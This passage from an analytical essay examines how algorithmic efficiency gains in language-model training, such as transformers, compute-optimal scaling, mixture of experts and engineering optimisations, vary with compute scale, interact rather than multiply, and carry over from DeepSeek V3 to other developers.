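The 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's larger exponent means its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives it an advantage that grows in proportion to C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The measured advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold over the range tested. A transformer without the newer components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those components seem to save about the same share of compute at every scale.

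Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical large training run in 2023. They calculated each change's share on a logarithmic scale, because the gains multiply in their model:

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
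| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | |

The second change corrected a mistake in how developers enlarged their models. OpenAI's 2020 advice implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and text should grow by about the same factor. The mistake wasted little compute in small training runs but more in large ones.

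The exact totals are not very reliable. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can move the overall gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. Epoch AI objected to an earlier version of the study because it extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. V3's pretraining used about 250 times as much compute as the end point of the revised version. However, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

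Every serious developer already used transformers and balanced model size with data by the time DeepSeek built V3, so the important question for V3's savings is whether the gain from mixture of experts also grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test this and instead used a constant twofold gain from earlier research.

That figure may be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies, one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both, the gain grew with compute. DeepSeek compared its own 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts with a dense model trained with about 8 × 10^22 FLOP and found a 2.5-fold saving. The estimates differ partly because the studies used different numbers of experts and measured performance differently. Together they make it likely that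 the gain increases with scale, but they don't show how large it was for V3.

### Small experiments can mislead in both directions

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Mixture of experts might be only 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10^20 FLOP, but four times as efficient at 10^25. If the gain rises by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, that factor is about 1.3, and the other values follow:

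| Training compute | Gain in Davidson's example |
|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 0.5 times |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.1 times |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.8 times |
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as for V3 | 3.5 times |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 times |

A university group testing the idea at 10^17 FLOP would conclude that it doubled the cost of training. A company testing it at 10^20 might reject it too, because extra communication between chips could easily cancel out a 10% saving in arithmetic.

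Reinforcement learning may also work better at scale, as Forethought suspects. DeepSeek might have abandoned the method if it had judged it only by its first attempts with small models. But later success with Alibaba's small mathematics model suggests that the base model's ability matters as well as its size.

Other gains shrink as models grow, as Muon's did in the independent tests. Filtering poor text out of the training data may even become harmful in large runs. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small runs, but with enough compute, not filtering worked best. A developer who relied on small tests would overestimate how much either method helps at scale.

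Testing a method at several sizes shows whether its benefit grows or shrinks with scale, and Moonshot used such experiments to choose K2's design. They become expensive as the runs get larger. At V3's speed and price, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $16,000 and one of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.6 million. A comparison needs at least two runs, one with the method and one without.

### Old baselines exaggerate the saving

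When efficiency gains depend on scale, the apparent rate of progress depends on what the new model is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers that all share the same design. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but it doesn't grow relative to dense transformers, over which the study assumes a constant twofold gain.

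A laboratory deciding whether to adopt a method needs to compare it with the laboratory's current model. V3's elevenfold saving over Llama 3.1 405B was available only to companies still training dense models. Google said in February 2024, ten months before V3, that its Gemini 1.5 Pro was a mixture of experts. Google therefore couldn't have saved elevenfold by switching to that design, though it could still have learned from V3's small experts or its load balancing.

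The error is much smaller if a company updates its baseline every year. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the new methods at the 2025 budget, the old ones need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. The second figure is about a quarter lower because it excludes the part of the gain that came from the larger run.

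### Why separate gains rarely multiply

Gundlach and colleagues found that combining several improvements gave a smaller efficiency gain than multiplying their individual gains would predict. For four newer transformer components, the predicted gain was 3.55 times. The measured gain was 1.33 times using fitted curves, or 2.7 times when comparing individual training runs. When they included the change from the LSTM to the transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain 7.9.

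One study suggests that the parts of a modern design are adapted to one another, so removing a part does more damage than adding it originally did good. Ablations, which remove parts to measure their effect, would therefore exaggerate each part's value. The study multiplies its 7.9-fold gain by rough estimates of the gains from mixture of experts, data and tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) to get about 76-fold for small runs, which by its own reasoning is probably too high.

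The experiment on data and model designs supports the same conclusion. The two gains, 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold, multiply to about 44-fold, but Dwarkesh Patel and Han measured a joint gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They still describe the two effects as mostly independent, because their sum explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Noise in the benchmark may account for some of the conflict.

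Engineering gains interact even more strongly, because they often remove the same delay. Suppose a chip spends one second computing and one second communicating in each step, roughly the balance that DeepSeek estimated for V3:

| Change | Time per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 seconds | – |
| Messages half the size | 1.5 seconds | 1.33 times |
| Arithmetic twice as fast | 1.5 seconds | 1.33 times |
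| Computing and communicating at the same time | 1 second | 2 times |
| Overlap and smaller messages | 1 second | 2 times |
| Overlap and faster arithmetic | 1 second | 2 times |
| All three | 0.5 seconds | 4 times |

Once the chip does arithmetic and communication at the same time, shrinking the messages alone saves no time, because the arithmetic still takes a second. Speeding up the arithmetic alone doesn't help either, because the chip still has to wait for its messages. Doing both doubles the speed again, which makes the total gain fourfold, slightly more than the 3.6 you get by multiplying the three separate gains. A developer with different hardware would start from a different balance between arithmetic and communication, and could get quite different results from the same methods.

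Gains of this kind are also limited. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit. V3's training run used about 39% of its chips' peak 16-bit throughput, counting attention operations, so better engineering could have made the same run at most 2.6 times as fast in that format.

The same essay warns against counting a gain twice. If a company buys more chips, sees utilisation fall from 60% to 40%, and then restores it to 60%, its engineers might report a 1.5-fold improvement. Multiplying that by the growth in chips would overestimate how much the company's training capacity has grown.

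Multiplying the advertised gains for the Chinese models can greatly overstate the combined saving. V3's elevenfold saving over Llama, Moonshot's twofold gain from Muon and its 2.5-fold gain for K3 multiply to 55. But a company that already trains mixtures of experts wouldn't get the elevenfold saving, and the independent tests suggest a 1.1-fold gain from Muon at the largest size they covered. That leaves a combined gain of less than threefold, and part of K3's 2.5-fold gain comes from better data rather than its design.

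### How far the savings transfer

The case that the savings carry over widely rests mainly on mixture of experts. Any developer can use the design, and companies in China, France, South Korea and the United States have trained models similar to V3. Press concluded from the reported GPU-hours that V3 follows the known scaling laws. If the gain grows with compute, the largest American laboratories should benefit even more than DeepSeek did. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the methods they studied reduce the compute needed only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets, and conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with the most compute.

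Even if all of this is true, the leading laboratories may save little. They may already have had mixtures of experts, good data and efficient software before DeepSeek published anything, and Anthropic has disclosed large gains of its own. DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow links help little on better hardware. Smaller developers have more to gain from the published designs, but they lack the accompanying data and practical experience.

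Companies that adopted these designs could help show whether the savings carry over by reporting the GPU-hours they needed for equally capable models before and after the change. A large drop soon after adoption would be evidence that the savings carry over widely, while a small one would suggest that the companies already had most of the benefit or couldn't reproduce the rest. Ablations at two or more compute levels above 10^22 FLOP would show which gains persist in large runs.

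The evidence so far differs by method. Mixture of experts has spread widely and probably becomes more valuable with scale, while Muon's advantage shrank in the most careful tests. Outsiders trying to reproduce R1's reinforcement learning fell well short at first but later beat DeepSeek's published result, which suggests that missing details mostly delay other developers rather than stop them.
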